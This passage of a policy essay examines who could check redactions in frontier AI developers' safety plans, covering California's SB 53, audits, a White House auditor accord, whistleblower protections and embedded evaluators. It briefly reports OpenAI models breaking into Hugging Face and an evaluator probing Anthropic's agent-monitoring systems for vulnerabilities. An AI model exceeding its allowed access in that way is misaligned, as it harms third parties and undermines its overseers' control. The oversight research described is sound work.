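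This definition seems broad enough to include redactions, because a developer needs some process for deciding which cuts SB 53 allows. However, the laws regulate who may conduct an audit and do not appear to require frontier developers to commission one. California does require operators of companion chatbots to submit to independent audits of how they protect children (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). OpenAI supported the two auditing laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards for AI audits were still developing.

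Illinois law requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, according to the text quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). An auditor could probably question a redaction on this basis. But the developer is allowed to redact the auditor's report before officials see it, and might try to remove any criticism of its redactions.

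Other rules cover testing models rather than editing documents. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their models. The Massachusetts Senate passed a similar requirement in July, but the House version of the bill omits it. The two chambers have until January 5 to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

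### The White House accord

Under a voluntary accord they signed in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each promised the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The auditor's job is "to monitor model safety", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the companies' other commitments. By the end of December, each company will form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. No date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

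None of these commitments mentions published plans or redactions. An auditor who monitors a model's safety will presumably read internal documents, and might notice that the public version leaves out something important. The auditor's contract would determine whether anyone outside the company heard about it. A company that wanted to reassure the public could add a requirement that the auditor read every redaction and publish an opinion on it.

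### Employees who have read the full text

ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on media reports, the Attorney General's suspicions and tips from whistleblowers.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting certain problems to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company.

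The definition of a covered employee leaves out contractors, unpaid advisers and most of a company's ordinary staff. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An editor who prepared the redacted version might know better than anyone why the company cut a sentence, and still not be covered.

That editor would have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency. Federal trade-secret law also gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation. Neither law gives the editor similar protection for sending the text to a newspaper.

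SB 53 allows only necessary redactions, so an employee who has read the full framework could lawfully report an unjustified one to the Attorney General as a possible violation. The position is less clear for documents that a company publishes voluntarily, such as Anthropic's risk reports. An employee who objected to a cut in one of these might have to argue that the cut made a statement about catastrophic risk misleading, which is harder to show than that it was unnecessary.

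### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a team with "ongoing, employee-like access" that would verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea in September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation and said that Anthropic had begun working with some.

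Evaluators of this kind could find facts that appear in neither the full report nor the public version. They could read the incident log, talk to the person who ran a test, and notice that its result was missing from the draft.

Charnock and colleagues describe two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

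The same paper recommends terms that would suit a reviewer of redactions. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would see each report first and would have a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information, but it could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. The evaluators would say whether any removal was material to their conclusions. If the company refused them a document, it would have to tell them why.

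OpenAI has made a more limited start, signing agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the four as credible choices but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

### Objections to embedded evaluators

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One objection is that a company should not design its own supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei published the September plan. The comparison with banks supports Karpf's concern, because bank supervisors work for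 the government and a bank cannot make them leave.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* in September 2026. Under these conditions, evaluators would keep full editorial control and would not accept payment that depended on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replies that many of the forum's members share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry.

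*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds gaps in the forum's detailed standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about being invited back, a kind of pressure that METR has acknowledged in its own work.

A further objection is that evaluators may learn or change little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this objection in its title, and the six days at OpenAI illustrate it. Apollo Research, which evaluates models itself, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

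Companies also worry about leaks, because an evaluator who works in their offices will overhear trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before they work for a competitor. If the waiting period also covered jobs at the company under review, it would reduce the conflict of interest that Bak-Coleman describes.

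A federal law could make access compulsory. Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger of certain catastrophes would have to tell the department within 72 hours. An unjustified redaction would rarely qualify, so this duty would do little for readers of published plans. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

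The table compares the possible checkers. The entries on expertise and leaks are judgements, and they would vary with the people involved.

| | **Access to the full text** | **Expertise** | **Independence** | **Power to order release** | **Risk of leaks** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | Only in a lawsuit | Strong on law, weak on AI security | High | Yes for federal records, unclear under SB 53 | Low |
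| **Classification appeals panel** | Classified government documents only | Strong on state secrets | Outside the agency but inside the government | Yes, unless the president overrules it | Low |
| **Illinois auditor** | Whatever the audit requires | Depends on the firm | The developer chooses the auditor | None | Moderate |
| **Employee** | Often complete | High | Depends on the company for a salary | None | Low if the report goes to an official |
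| **Embedded evaluator** | As much as the company agrees to | High | Depends on the company for access | None | Moderate, because the evaluator sees much else |

### The failed drill by two routes

The fictional developer's framework still reads, "Alarms alert our security team whenever anyone copies model weights," followed by, "One sentence removed to protect cybersecurity." A security engineer who ran the drill knows that the removed sentence contradicts the one about alarms.

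The engineer could send the full text to California's Attorney General in confidence. If the Attorney General sued, the developer would have to defend the redaction, and the judge could ask for an itemised explanation and read the sentence in private. The developer's head of security would testify that a thief could learn from "nineteen days" how slowly to copy. The judge might well accept this, since judges usually defer on security, but could still find that the developer should have published the rest of the sentence.

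Under SB 53, the developer could then owe a fine of up to $1 million. The law does not expressly let a judge order publication, so the public might see the withheld sentence only if the company released it as part of a settlement. The case could easily take two years. By then the company might have replaced the alarms, and customers would have relied on a false claim.

An embedded evaluator might be much faster. Suppose one finds the record of the drill in February, compares it with the framework, and writes in the next quarterly report, "The company removed a test result that contradicts its claim about alarms. This omission is material." Under the terms Charnock and colleagues recommend, the company could delete the number of days but not the judgement. The public would know by the end of March not to rely on the alarms.

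An outside evaluation depends on a contract the company has to accept. If the company kept a right to veto the report, as Anthropic did when METR reviewed its redactions in 2026, it could block publication. The evaluator might also never see the drill. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments start with how a company monitors and restricts its AI agents and whether its models behave as intended. They leave the protection of model weights for later.

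If the company blocked an evaluator's report, the evaluator could try to tell the Attorney General instead. Federal trade-secret law would give the evaluator the same immunity it gives the engineer, but SB 53 bans retaliation only against employees, so the company could respond by ending the evaluator's access.
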